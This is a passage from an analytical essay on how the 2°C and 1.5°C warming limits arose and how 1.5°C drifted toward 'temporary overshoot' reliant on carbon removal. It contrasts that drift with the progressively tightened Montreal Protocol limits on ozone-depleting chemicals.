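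The lack of a visible build-up in the first months after New START expired doesn't show that the treaty was unnecessary. Crews could arm bombers within days, but adding warheads across a submarine fleet takes many months, and adding them to land-based missiles could take years. To comply with the treaty, the US Navy had closed four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening them, with work to begin after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to expire.

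## How 2°C became the climate limit and 1.5°C was added

Nearly every state has agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, although no government controls the planet's temperature. By contrast, the governments that limited nuclear weapons could each count what they had deployed and decide to deploy less. The 2°C figure goes back to an economist's rough guess, and governments adopted 1.5°C while their own pledges put the world on course to exceed 2°C.

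### From a rough guess to a European target

Nordhaus (1975), in *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*, sought the cheapest way to limit carbon dioxide in the air and needed a limit for his model. He knew of no earlier attempt to set one. He thought it reasonable to keep the climate within its normal long-term range, and reckoned that warming of more than 2 or 3°C above the 1970s average, rather than above pre-industrial levels, would take it outside anything in the past several hundred thousand years. The limit he used in the model was a doubling of carbon dioxide, which studies at the time expected to warm the planet by 0.6 to 2.4°C. The cheapest way to stay within that limit required no cuts until the 25-year period centred on 2020. He called his standards "rough guesses" and was not certain that he had even got the direction right.

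In 1990 an international advisory group described 2°C of warming as an upper limit beyond which the risk of grave damage to ecosystems would rise rapidly, according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. The group also warned that warming beyond 1°C might set off rapid and unpredictable responses, as Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) recounts, but politicians took up the higher figure. The UN climate convention of 1992 committed its members to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but gave no number.

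In 1995 the WBGU, a council that advises the German government on global change, offered a derivation of the 2°C limit in *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien*. The council started from the range of global average temperatures in recent geological history, from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the warm period before it. It widened this range by half a degree at each end, which put the ceiling at 16.6°C. The average in 1995 was 15.3°C, so a further 1.3°C of warming would reach the ceiling. The planet had already warmed by half a degree or slightly more, which brings the total to roughly 2°C.

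Without the half-degree margin, the same reasoning would have put the ceiling only 0.8°C above the 1995 level, or about 1.3 to 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. The council said it had chosen generous assumptions to avoid overstating the cuts required. It also proposed limiting the rate of warming to 0.2°C per decade. Later policy dropped that limit, and warming now exceeds it.

In June 1996 the environment ministers of the European Union (EU), including Germany's Angela Merkel, adopted the 2°C limit. Climática's *1.5 and 2°C* credits the WBGU and its vice-president, the physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, with persuading Merkel. The ministers' text, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Climate Change*, said temperatures should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level and that carbon dioxide should "therefore" stay below 550 parts per million.

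That was about twice the pre-industrial concentration, the same doubling that Nordhaus had used. But according to *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, by Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, a doubling would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C in the long run, so 550 parts per million would meet the 2°C limit only if the climate responded weakly. By 2009 the debate had moved to 450 parts per million. The limit stayed at 2°C while the emissions it seemed to allow shrank, whereas governments usually allow more when they redefine a limit.

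### Copenhagen and Cancún

For another decade 2°C was mainly a European position. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries but did not mention 2°C. At the 2008 summit of the G8, a group of leading economies, American diplomats reportedly removed references to 2°C from a draft that Merkel had proposed.

The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 failed to produce a new binding treaty. The leaders who stayed to the end wrote a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord, which recognised "the scientific view that the increase in global temperature should be below 2°C". Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, found that scientists had never clearly recommended that limit. Although the accord attributed the number to scientists, the IPCC cited it as a proposal of the European Union.

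The conference took note of the Accord but did not adopt it, and the sentence about 2°C gave no baseline for measuring the warming. A year later, in Cancún, the convention's members formally agreed to hold warming "below 2°C above pre-industrial levels".

Before Copenhagen, negotiators had been discussing a set of linked targets, including greenhouse gas concentrations. They agreed only on 2°C, which Cointe and her co-authors describe as the easiest formulation to understand but also the vaguest and the least directly binding. McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, trace a longer shift from stabilising concentrations in 1992 to percentage cuts at Kyoto, then to specific concentrations, cumulative carbon budgets and finally temperature. They argue that each change let governments put off cuts by pointing to some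 future technology, most recently carbon removal, though they accept that this could have happened without anyone intending it.

Better models also help to explain the sequence, since scientists in the 1990s could not link emissions closely to temperatures. But the practical effect was much as McLaren and Markusson describe. A government that promises to cut emissions by 8% by 2012 knows what it has to do, and everyone can see in 2013 whether it did, but a promise to help hold warming below 2°C does not commit a government to cutting emissions by any particular amount.

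### What the number measures

The limit applies to global mean surface temperature, which is averaged across the world's land and oceans. Knutti and colleagues think this is the best available quantity for a climate target because people have measured it for more than a century, it is clearly related to damage at the global scale, and it rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that humans have emitted.

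The limit's main technical defect is its baseline. IPCC assessments have used "pre-industrial" to mean 1750, but instrumental records of global temperature begin only in about 1850. Using the 1850–1900 average instead would make scientific sense, but it would leave out the warming that had probably already happened by then, perhaps as much as 0.2°C. The choice is contentious because it also affects how much blame falls on the countries that industrialised first.

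The climate does not change abruptly at exactly 2°C. Knutti and his co-authors expect most global changes in the physical climate to remain fairly smooth below about 4°C, although the damage grows faster than the temperature. The number of very hot days, for example, rises about sixfold with 1°C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2°C. Some parts of the climate, such as the Greenland ice sheet, may have real thresholds, but scientists know more about the consequences of crossing them than about where they lie. Scientists can estimate the damage at each level of warming, but their estimates don't settle how much damage is acceptable, or whether an average is a fair measure when some places suffer far more than others. Knutti and his co-authors therefore call 2°C a compromise between what policymakers thought possible and what they thought desirable.

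In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, Pielke takes this as a reason to concentrate on other targets. In *Targets in International Climate Policy*, Otto and Held (2022) defend 2°C as an application of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they know its exact size. The climate scientist Richard Betts compares the 2°C target to a speed limit. The danger at a given speed depends on the road and the driver, but a simple general limit works better than thousands of individual ones.

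The 2°C limit is as arbitrary a number as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, but it is harder to enforce. Police can stop a driver who does 60, whereas nobody has that power over the world's emissions, and at 2.1°C it would be too late to prevent the warming that had already happened. The temperature limit also applies to all countries collectively, like a speed limit on the average speed of all the cars in a country, which many drivers would ignore.

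### Whether a temperature can guide policy

In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and Charles Kennel, a former director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, argued in *Nature* that governments should drop the 2°C goal. They thought it was effectively out of reach and let politicians look serious while achieving little. They also thought it measured the wrong thing. Surface temperatures had risen slowly since 1998, while the planet had kept gaining heat, most of it in the oceans. A minister can't tell from the global temperature whether last year's policies worked or what to do next year. Victor and Kennel proposed that governments instead track several "vital signs", such as carbon dioxide concentrations and the heat content of the oceans.

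Oliver Geden, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, was more concerned that no government has to answer for breaking a temperature limit, because none can break it alone. Advisers can also nearly always find a scenario in which the world still meets the limit by assuming enough carbon removal later. In 2013 he wrote that once 2°C became plainly unattainable, policymakers could treat it as a benchmark that the world may exceed for a time, adopt a weaker limit, or give up on such limits. He later argued that net zero emissions was a better target, because a single country can adopt it and others can check its progress.

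Knutti and colleagues considered most of the alternatives to a temperature limit and found them worse. Ocean heat records are short, and deep-ocean warming lags by centuries and has little to do with damage on land. Greenhouse gas concentrations are easy to measure, but temperatures would keep changing for decades even if concentrations stayed constant.

A temperature limit can also be converted into a limit on emissions, at least for the world as a whole:

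ΔT ≈ k × E

Here ΔT is the warming from carbon dioxide, E is the total amount emitted, and k is about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, according to the IPCC's 2021 assessment. Half a degree of further warming from carbon dioxide alone corresponds to about 1,100 billion tonnes, or some 27 years of emissions at 40 billion tonnes a year. But the likely range for k is 0.27 to 0.63°C, so the same warming could correspond to anywhere from about 800 billion to 1,850 billion tonnes.

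This answers the objection that a temperature limit has no implications for policy, but it doesn't solve the political problem of dividing the total among countries, which negotiators had avoided by agreeing on a temperature.

Supporters also argue that the limit influenced policy. AirClim (2025), a Swedish environmental group, holds that 2°C helped shape the targets that the European Union, Japan, Mexico, South Africa and others set for 2020. These governments did refer to it, though they might have set similar targets without it. Knutti and colleagues concluded that the limit had been a useful reference point for discussions but had failed to bring about the necessary emissions cuts. Emissions grew through most of the years in which 2°C gained acceptance.

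### How 1.5°C entered

Many low-lying island states never accepted that 2°C was safe. Some consist of coral atolls only a few metres above sea level, where rising water and the loss of reefs are threats even below 2°C of warming. In 2009 the Alliance of Small Island States, which negotiates as a bloc, called for a limit well below 1.5°C, and its campaigners took up the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Larger countries kept 2°C at Copenhagen and Cancún but agreed to a review that would consider 1.5°C.

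The review ran from 2013 to 2015. More than 70 experts presented evidence to government delegates and answered their questions. The final report rejected the idea of 2°C as a "guardrail" between safe and dangerous warming. It recast 2°C as an upper limit, a "defence line" that governments should defend stringently, and added that less warming would be better. The experts acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust but advised pushing the line as low as possible.

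At the Paris conference in December 2015, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, Tony de Brum, brought together a coalition of island, African and European governments that the United States also joined. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement commits its parties to holding warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to "pursuing efforts" to keep it to 1.5°C. A government can pursue efforts and fail without breaking its commitment. In return for the 1.5°C goal, the island states accepted a clause in the decision adopting the Agreement, which specifies that the Agreement's article on loss and damage from climate change gives no basis for liability or compensation.

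The revision was justified, because governments tightened the limit as it came closer, after experts had told them that serious harm begins earlier than they had assumed. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels kept rising, from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 35 billion in 2015 and more than 37 billion in 2024. In the Paris decision, which adopted the stricter limit, governments also noted with concern that their pledges would lead to greenhouse gas emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, when even the old 2°C limit required about 40 billion.

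Governments were also replacing Kyoto's binding national limits with pledges that each would write for itself. This was less of a loss than it sounds, because the United States had never joined the protocol and China had no limit under it. But it is easy to tighten a distant collective goal when no country has to do more as a result.

The 1.5°C limit had some effect. The Paris conference asked the IPCC for a report on it, which concluded in 2018 that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050. Britain wrote that date into law the next year. *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris (2016)* had argued that the goal was feasible but required "transformational change across the board of modernity". According to the MIT Climate Portal, efforts so far are not enough to meet either limit.

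### What the Paris Agreement left open

The Agreement does not divide the task of meeting its temperature goals among countries. Each party must submit a pledge every five years and explain why it is fair and ambitious, but no formula connects the pledges to 1.5°C or 2°C. If the pledges together fall short, no particular country is at fault. The parties also review their collective progress every five years, and they have agreed that this review will not single out any party.

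The Paris Agreement contains no penalties, and the committee that oversees compliance may help governments but not punish them. Any party can leave on a year's notice, and the United States has done so twice, in 2020 and in January 2026. The International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that governments have limited discretion in writing their pledges, and that a state that breaches its climate duties may owe compensation. The opinion is not binding, and a claimant would still have to show how much of the harm one country had caused.

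The parties also did not specify how to determine when warming has passed the limit. A warm phase of the Pacific Ocean can lift a single year 0.1 or 0.2°C above the trend, so one hot year is weak evidence that the limit has been passed. Averaging over 20 years removes most of this variation but delays detection. If the planet is warming by 0.2°C per decade, the average of the past 20 years is about 0.2°C below the current level, so it reaches 1.5°C about ten years after the warming itself does.

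Article 2 also leaves unclear whether warming may temporarily exceed the limit. Just before the Paris conference, Knutti and colleagues pointed out that nobody had decided whether a temperature target was a threshold never to be exceeded or a long-term goal that could be exceeded temporarily. They already thought the world was unlikely to meet a 1.5°C target without exceeding it for a time. "Holding" warming well below 2°C suggests a ceiling, but a government could claim to be pursuing efforts towards 1.5°C whether warming was above or below that level.

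## From a 1.5°C limit to temporary overshoot

The Paris Agreement left open whether warming could pass 1.5°C and later fall back below it. Climate scientists and UN officials have since said that it can, and they call this overshoot. Every pathway they now call consistent with 1.5°C includes decades of overshoot. The limit, which many people took to mean that warming should never exceed 1.5°C, now means in practice that warming should be back at 1.5°C by 2100.

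### What "no or limited overshoot" allowed

The meaning of the 1.5°C limit began to shift before warming was close to it. For its 2018 report on 1.5°C, the IPCC sorted modelled emissions pathways by the warming each would cause. Its main benchmark was a group with "no or limited overshoot", which had at least an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C in 2100, with any earlier excess generally under 0.1°C. Only nine of the 53 pathways had at least even odds of staying below 1.5°C all century, while the other 44 would probably exceed it and then fall back below it.

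The IPCC's 2022 report kept the label "limits warming to 1.5°C", but a pathway could now qualify even if it would probably exceed that level temporarily. It needed a better than even chance of being below 1.5°C in 2100 and no more than a 67% chance of exceeding 1.5°C before then. The excess could reach about 0.1°C and last for several decades. A separate category covered pathways that returned to 1.5°C after a "high overshoot" of 0.1 to 0.3°C.

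There was a reasonable case for some tolerance, because nobody can predict the climate's response to within a tenth of a degree, so no pathway can guarantee staying below an exact temperature. But the definition applied the limit mainly in 2100, so a large overshoot in mid-century differed from a small one only in size.

### How models met the target with later removal

Most of these pathways come from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy, land and climate together. A modeller typically sets a target, and the model finds the cheapest way to meet it. The model discounts future costs, so they count for less than present ones. Suppose the discount rate is 5% a year, avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $60 today, and removing a tonne from the air will cost $200 in 2080. Discounted over 54 years, that $200 counts as about $14. The cheapest pathway therefore emits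 the tonne now and removes it later, unless the modeller restricts how much removal the model can use.

Removal also lets models meet targets that would otherwise be out of reach. When emissions have nearly used up the carbon budget for 1.5°C, a model without removal can find no solution. A model with removal can let emissions exceed the budget and remove the excess later through net-negative emissions, which means people take more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in.

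The models relied mainly on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which means growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. McLaren and Markusson note that BECCS was easier to model than other kinds of removal, although hardly anyone had built it. According to Land and Climate Review's *What does the IPCC say about carbon removal?*, even the IPCC's 2022 pathways with "limited or no overshoot" needed a median of 220 billion tonnes of net removal between net zero and 2100, and some needed more than 660 billion. For comparison, the world emitted about 39 billion tonnes in 2021. Global Tipping Points' *Carbon dioxide removal* (2023) calls the scale of later removal in most ambitious pathways "speculative".

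### Five targets and the technologies behind them

McLaren and Markusson see this as the latest instance of an older pattern. They trace five forms of target since 1992, each of which came with its own expected technology.

| Phase | Form of the target | Technologies expected to help | What came of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable concentrations at a safe level | Efficiency, forests, nuclear power | Britain's nuclear revival produced one more plant |
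| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture at power stations | Some switching from coal to gas, but little carbon capture beyond research facilities |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Concentrations, such as 450 parts per million | Carbon capture on fossil fuel plants, with BECCS in some models | Negligible use |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A cumulative carbon budget | BECCS | Negligible use |
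| Paris, 2015 | A temperature | BECCS and other removal, such as machines that filter the air | Still unproven at scale when they wrote |

McLaren and Markusson argue that what they call "technologies of prevarication" delay climate action. In their account, modellers first include a technology as an option that would make the target cheaper to meet. Governments then feel less urgency about costly measures that already work, and emissions keep rising. After some years the target is unreachable without the technology, which still barely exists, and negotiators adopt a new form of target that leaves room for the next technology. The delay shifts the risk to people in the future and in poorer countries. McLaren and Markusson expect modellers to turn next to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth if politicians keep asking for pathways to 1.5°C.

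The amount of carbon dioxide removed so far supports them. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) found only three BECCS plants operating in 2025, all in the United States. Together they removed about half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide. This was less than in 2023, partly because the largest plant had stopped injecting carbon dioxide for almost a year after fluid moved unexpectedly underground.

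The claim that these promises caused the delay is harder to establish, because governments had many other reasons to put off expensive cuts. McLaren and Markusson take their examples mainly from Britain, which has roughly halved its emissions since 1990, in part by switching fuels. They give little space to wind and solar power, which have grown faster than even optimistic forecasts predicted. Some technological promises were worth believing, but governments could not easily tell in advance which ones. Still, a plan that needs one untested technology to succeed is a poor plan, even if the technology ends up working.

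### The new pathway of October 2026

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual estimate of the "emissions gap", the difference between the greenhouse gases countries will emit in a given year if they keep their pledges and the amount they could emit on a pathway to the temperature limit. The size of the gap depends on which pathway UNEP chooses.

In November 2025 UNEP found that average warming over several decades would exceed 1.5°C, very likely within ten years, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). UNEP also examined a pathway with about 0.3°C of overshoot, but still measured the emissions gap against an older pathway in which emissions began to fall in 2020. On 2 September 2026 it published a report on overshoot, which Health Policy Watch described as the first by a UN agency to treat 1.5°C as out of reach. To stay below 1.5°C, the world could emit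 only 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2026 onward, a little over three years' worth at current rates.

The next gap report came out on 21 October. In its summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP concludes that the world can no longer keep overshoot of 1.5°C below 0.1°C. UNEP replaced the old benchmark with the "lowest possible" overshoot still achievable in models.

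| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions begin to fall | 2020 | 2025 |
| Peak warming | About 1.6°C | 1.7–1.8°C |
| Average yearly cut required | 5.0%, from 2019 to 2030 | 5.7%, from 2025 to 2035 |
| Gap in 2035 if countries keep all pledges, including those conditional on outside help | 25 billion tonnes | 16 billion tonnes |

The gap was therefore 9 billion tonnes smaller than it would have been under the previous year's pathway, although new pledges had made a negligible difference. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, wrote that the smaller gap was "NOT a sign of progress" and had shrunk "because the benchmark has worsened" (Rogelj, 2026).

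UNEP showed the change openly, printing the old pathway on the same chart as the new one and giving the gap for each. The new benchmark is stricter in one respect, since it requires faster annual emissions cuts than the old one. Countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, whereas their pledges amount to 11–15%.

The modellers had also tightened their assumptions. In the new pathway, the near-term growth of wind, solar, nuclear power and carbon storage has to reflect current trends and projects already planned. Other constraints protect food supplies and biodiversity and limit bioenergy use. Looser assumptions might have allowed the pathway to show a smaller overshoot, so in this case the modellers did the opposite of what McLaren and Markusson feared.

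However, UNEP now calls a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C the lowest possible, and in 2022 the IPCC would have categorized a pathway with that peak as "high overshoot". A UK government study also used "High Overshoot" for a peak of 1.8°C, and "Low Overshoot" for 1.6°C. UNEP's updated pathway for 2°C peaks at 1.9°C, with the same 66% odds. Until about 2050, then, the pathways for the two limits differ by only 0.1 or 0.2°C. The stricter limit differs mainly in the promise to bring temperatures back down in the second half of the century.

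### The removal needed to come back down

The formula that links warming to total emissions also gives a rough size for that promise. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, and removing it should cool the planet by roughly as much:

removal ≈ (fall in temperature ÷ 0.45) × 1,000 billion tonnes

Lowering temperatures by 0.2°C requires removing about 440 billion tonnes of CO2, and lowering them by 0.3°C requires removing about 670 billion. UNEP's own rule of thumb, which is to remove five years of current emissions for every 0.1°C, gives 400 to 600 billion for the same range. Because the climate's sensitivity is uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from about 320 billion to 1,100 billion.

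People now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, removing 440 to 670 billion tonnes would take 200 to 300 years. Nearly all present removal comes from planting and regrowing forests, which need land and can burn. Newer methods, including BECCS and charcoal that farmers mix into soil, remove about 0.002 billion tonnes a year, so at their current rate they would take more than 200,000 years to do it alone.

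Even this comparison is too favourable, because current removal offsets only about 5% of the carbon dioxide people emit. The temperature will not start to fall until removal exceeds all remaining emissions, unless cuts in other gases contribute. Spreading the task over the 50 years from 2050 to 2100 would require removing 9 to 13 billion tonnes a year, on top of the removal needed to cancel remaining emissions. National pledges add up to 3.6 billion tonnes of total removal in 2050.

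UNEP's estimate of the removal needed for its new pathway is lower, at roughly 320 billion tonnes over the century. One likely reason is that UNEP gives different odds for the peak and the return, with a 66% chance of keeping the peak to 1.7–1.8°C but only about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. At 50% odds the lowest peak is around 1.7°C, according to JPI Climate (2026), so the fall would be closer to 0.2°C than 0.3°C. Methane breaks down in the air within about a decade, so cutting it would also provide some of the cooling. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger total of 841 billion tonnes from 2023 to 2100, but it includes removal that only cancels continuing emissions.

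If every government did everything the pathway requires, starting now, there would still be about a 50% chance that warming would be above 1.5°C in 2100.

Carbon removal could grow quickly. The newer methods have expanded by 36% a year since 2020, and to meet the pathways they would have to grow at a rate between those of solar panels and electric cars, the fastest-growing climate technologies so far. But companies have recently achieved only a fifth of the capacity they projected, and Microsoft alone has bought 82% of the credits for newer methods. In *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios*, Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues (2026) found that delaying action by ten years raised peak warming by about 0.15°C, lengthened the time above 1.5°C from 55 years to 68, and added more than 150 billion tonnes to the removal required.

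### When anyone would know

No official body has yet declared that warming has passed the Paris limit, although 2024 was more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial average. One hot year isn't enough to show that the limit has been passed, and a 20-year average lags about ten years behind the warming. If the underlying trend reached 1.5°C in 2030, the average would not confirm it until early 2041. By then, at 0.2°C per decade, warming would be about 1.7°C, near the peak of UNEP's new pathway, and governments would have lost most of the time they had to lower that peak.

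UNEP avoided this delay by relying on projections. It announced that the breach was unavoidable before any long-term average could confirm it, whereas officials usually wait for proof that a red line has been crossed.

Confirming that temperatures had returned to the limit would be even harder. In the scenarios of Gidden and colleagues, warming falls by 0.24 to 0.37°C between mid-century and 2100, or about 0.05 to 0.07°C per decade. Natural variation can change a single year's temperature by two or three times the decline per decade. A 20-year average centred on 2100 would need measurements up to 2110, more than 80 years after the officials who adopted the target could last have been held to it.

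### Overshoot in the summit texts

Governments have gradually adopted the word "overshoot". The Paris Agreement does not mention it. At the Dubai summit in 2023, the parties used the IPCC's phrase, recognising how deeply emissions would have to fall to limit warming to 1.5°C "with no or limited overshoot". In that text, the phrase set a high standard because it excluded pathways that exceed 1.5°C by a larger margin.

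In July 2025 an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice strengthened the legal standing of the 1.5°C limit. The opinion treated 1.5°C, rather than "well below 2°C", as the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal" (quoted by the COP Universities Alliance). The judges relied on later summit decisions in which governments resolved to pursue the lower figure. The opinion makes it harder for a government to argue that 2°C is the real limit. It is less useful against a government that accepts 1.5°C but plans to meet it in 2100, because calling 1.5°C the primary goal does not settle how long the world may spend above it.

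Four months later, at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, governments again resolved to pursue 1.5°C and added that they would "limit both the magnitude and the duration of any temperature overshoot". They did not specify how large that overshoot could be, although in Dubai they had said they wanted a pathway with hardly any.

Negotiators at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, went further in a draft dated 19 November 2026, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The draft expressed "deep concern" that peak warming "is projected to exceed 1.5°C", warned that some of the harm would be irreversible, and proposed a high-level discussion of overshoot the following year. It also repeated the Belém promise almost word for word.

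The summit did not adopt a cover decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final version, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on language that over 100 developing countries did not support. They write for the Third World Network, which is sympathetic to those countries, but both accounts agree that the dispute was over fossil fuels. Neither suggests that anyone blocked the text because it said warming would pass 1.5°C.

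### Surrender or honesty

Andreas Malm and Wim Carton, in *Overshoot* (2024), regard the idea of temporary overshoot as a surrender. In their account, meeting the limit would have required governments to close mines, wells and power stations long before the owners had recovered their investment. Governments were unwilling to do that, and the prospect of reversing the damage later made their refusal look like a plan. Malm and Carton put more weight on the interests of fossil fuel companies than McLaren and Markusson do, but both pairs argue that the promise of a remedy in the distant future is used to excuse inaction now.

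*Overconfidence in Climate Overshoot* (2024), by the climate scientist Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues, argues on physical grounds that governments should not count on returning to 1.5°C after exceeding it. The climate may respond more strongly than expected, in which case the planned carbon removal would not bring temperatures back down. Schleussner and colleagues calculate that insuring against this would require the capacity to remove several hundred billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide, and they doubt that it can be built sustainably. Even if temperatures did return to 1.5°C, extinct species would not come back and seas would keep rising for centuries. They do not oppose trying to return, since lower temperatures would still reduce long-term damage such as sea level rise.

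Even a temporary overshoot could do lasting damage to coral reefs. According to Dawn, warming of 1.5°C would destroy at least 70% of them, and 2°C would destroy 99%. A peak of 1.8°C lies between these levels, and a reef that dies in 2050 may not grow back even if the water is cooler by 2100.

Climate Analytics, a research institute, accepts that overshoot is inevitable but criticized how UNEP presented it. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), it complained that UNEP's September report contained little about phasing out fossil fuels.

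UNEP's defence is that the alternative was to mislead people. Emissions had not fallen from 2020, as some pathways assumed, and anyone who planned flood defences around those pathways would have built them too low. As recently as 2024, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, still called 1.5°C "just about possible", according to SRM360. UNEP called overshoot "by no means an acceptable or preferred pathway" but "the best remaining option", as quoted by Eos. Its head, Inger Andersen, insisted that 1.5°C "is still the goal", to be approached "from above", Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Another UN office, UNRIC, was blunter and called the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable" in the headline of *Climate* (2026), its summary of the October findings.

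Defenders can also argue that the limit may have done some good even if the world misses it. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections based on their pledges pointed to 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. By 2025, UNEP estimated 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully delivered their pledges. The COP31 draft claimed a larger improvement, from "more than 4°C according to some projections" to about 2.6°C, but it compared projections from before the Agreement with one that assumes every country meets its pledges. The 2026 estimate under current policies is 2.8°C. Cheaper solar and wind power would have lowered the projections somewhat even without a temperature limit, though government support helped make them cheap.

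IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026) puts warming at 2.6°C if countries fully meet their pledges. That is higher than the previous year's estimate because of changes in who takes part in the Paris Agreement and revised figures for past emissions. Rogelj mainly blames the reversal of climate policy in the United States.

The two sides are partly judging different things. UNEP was right to stop using a pathway that nobody could follow, and it disclosed what it had done. But the limit has eroded, by the test that separates erosion from justified revision. It loosened just as warming reached it, and the only new evidence was that governments had not cut emissions in time, not that 1.5°C was safer than scientists had thought.

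Unlike the old benchmark, the new one will rise whenever governments delay, because UNEP defines it as the lowest overshoot still possible. Every five years of emissions at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to the peak. UNEP could keep publishing a "lowest possible" pathway at 1.9°C and then 2°C, as long as its models still allowed enough carbon removal to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. Governments could prevent this by agreeing on a maximum peak and a maximum number of years above 1.5°C. In the Belém text, they promise to limit both but give no figures.

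## The Montreal Protocol, whose limits grew stricter

Governments loosened the 1.5°C limit as warming reached it, but since 1987 they have repeatedly tightened limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine that breaks it down. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since joined.

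The Protocol limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume in a year. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Each country has its own limit and reports against it annually, so a breach can be traced to a particular country, unlike a breach of the Paris temperature goals.

### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

These were the successive CFC limits for developed countries, measured against each country's level in 1986.

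| Agreed at | Interim cuts | Full phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996, except for agreed essential uses |

The first agreement was cautious. The original text (EUR-Lex) required the 50% cut unless a two-thirds majority of the parties decided otherwise. Another clause let countries finish CFC plants already under construction if they did so by the end of 1990 and kept consumption below 0.5 kg per person (University of Oslo, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). Negotiators wrote this clause for the Soviet Union, which had new plants in its five-year plan.

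The parties never used their power to cancel the 50% cut. Research flights into the ozone hole in August and September 1987 linked the ozone loss to chlorine, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too. That month DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990) set a date for a complete phase-out and scheduled a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule".

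In London, the parties also removed the 20% cut due in 1993, which left the 1986 level as the limit until 1995. This made little difference, though dropping a near limit while tightening a distant one is usually a bad sign. Developed countries were already cutting faster than the schedule required, and two years later the parties brought the large cuts forward.

At Copenhagen, the scientist Robert Watson told delegates that ozone loss was "significantly more serious" than when they had last met to revise the schedule. The ozone hole had extended over inhabited parts of Chile and Argentina for the first time, and ozone over northern Europe had fallen 20% below normal in January 1992. According to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* (1992), these data led the delegates to bring the phase-out forward. The new text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992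 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992), also ended production of halons, used in fire extinguishers, from 1994. Both revisions pass the test that separates justified revision from erosion, because they tightened the limits in response to new evidence of harm.

Developing countries with low consumption got about ten more years, and their CFC phase-out date became 2010.

### Limits on the substitutes

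Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone. At Copenhagen the parties capped each developed country's HCFCs at its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1% of its CFC consumption that year. Three years later they lowered the 3.1% to 2.8%, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further tightening in 1997, 1999 and 2007. The 2007 decision brought the phase-out in developing countries forward from 2040 to 2030, apart from small amounts for servicing old equipment.

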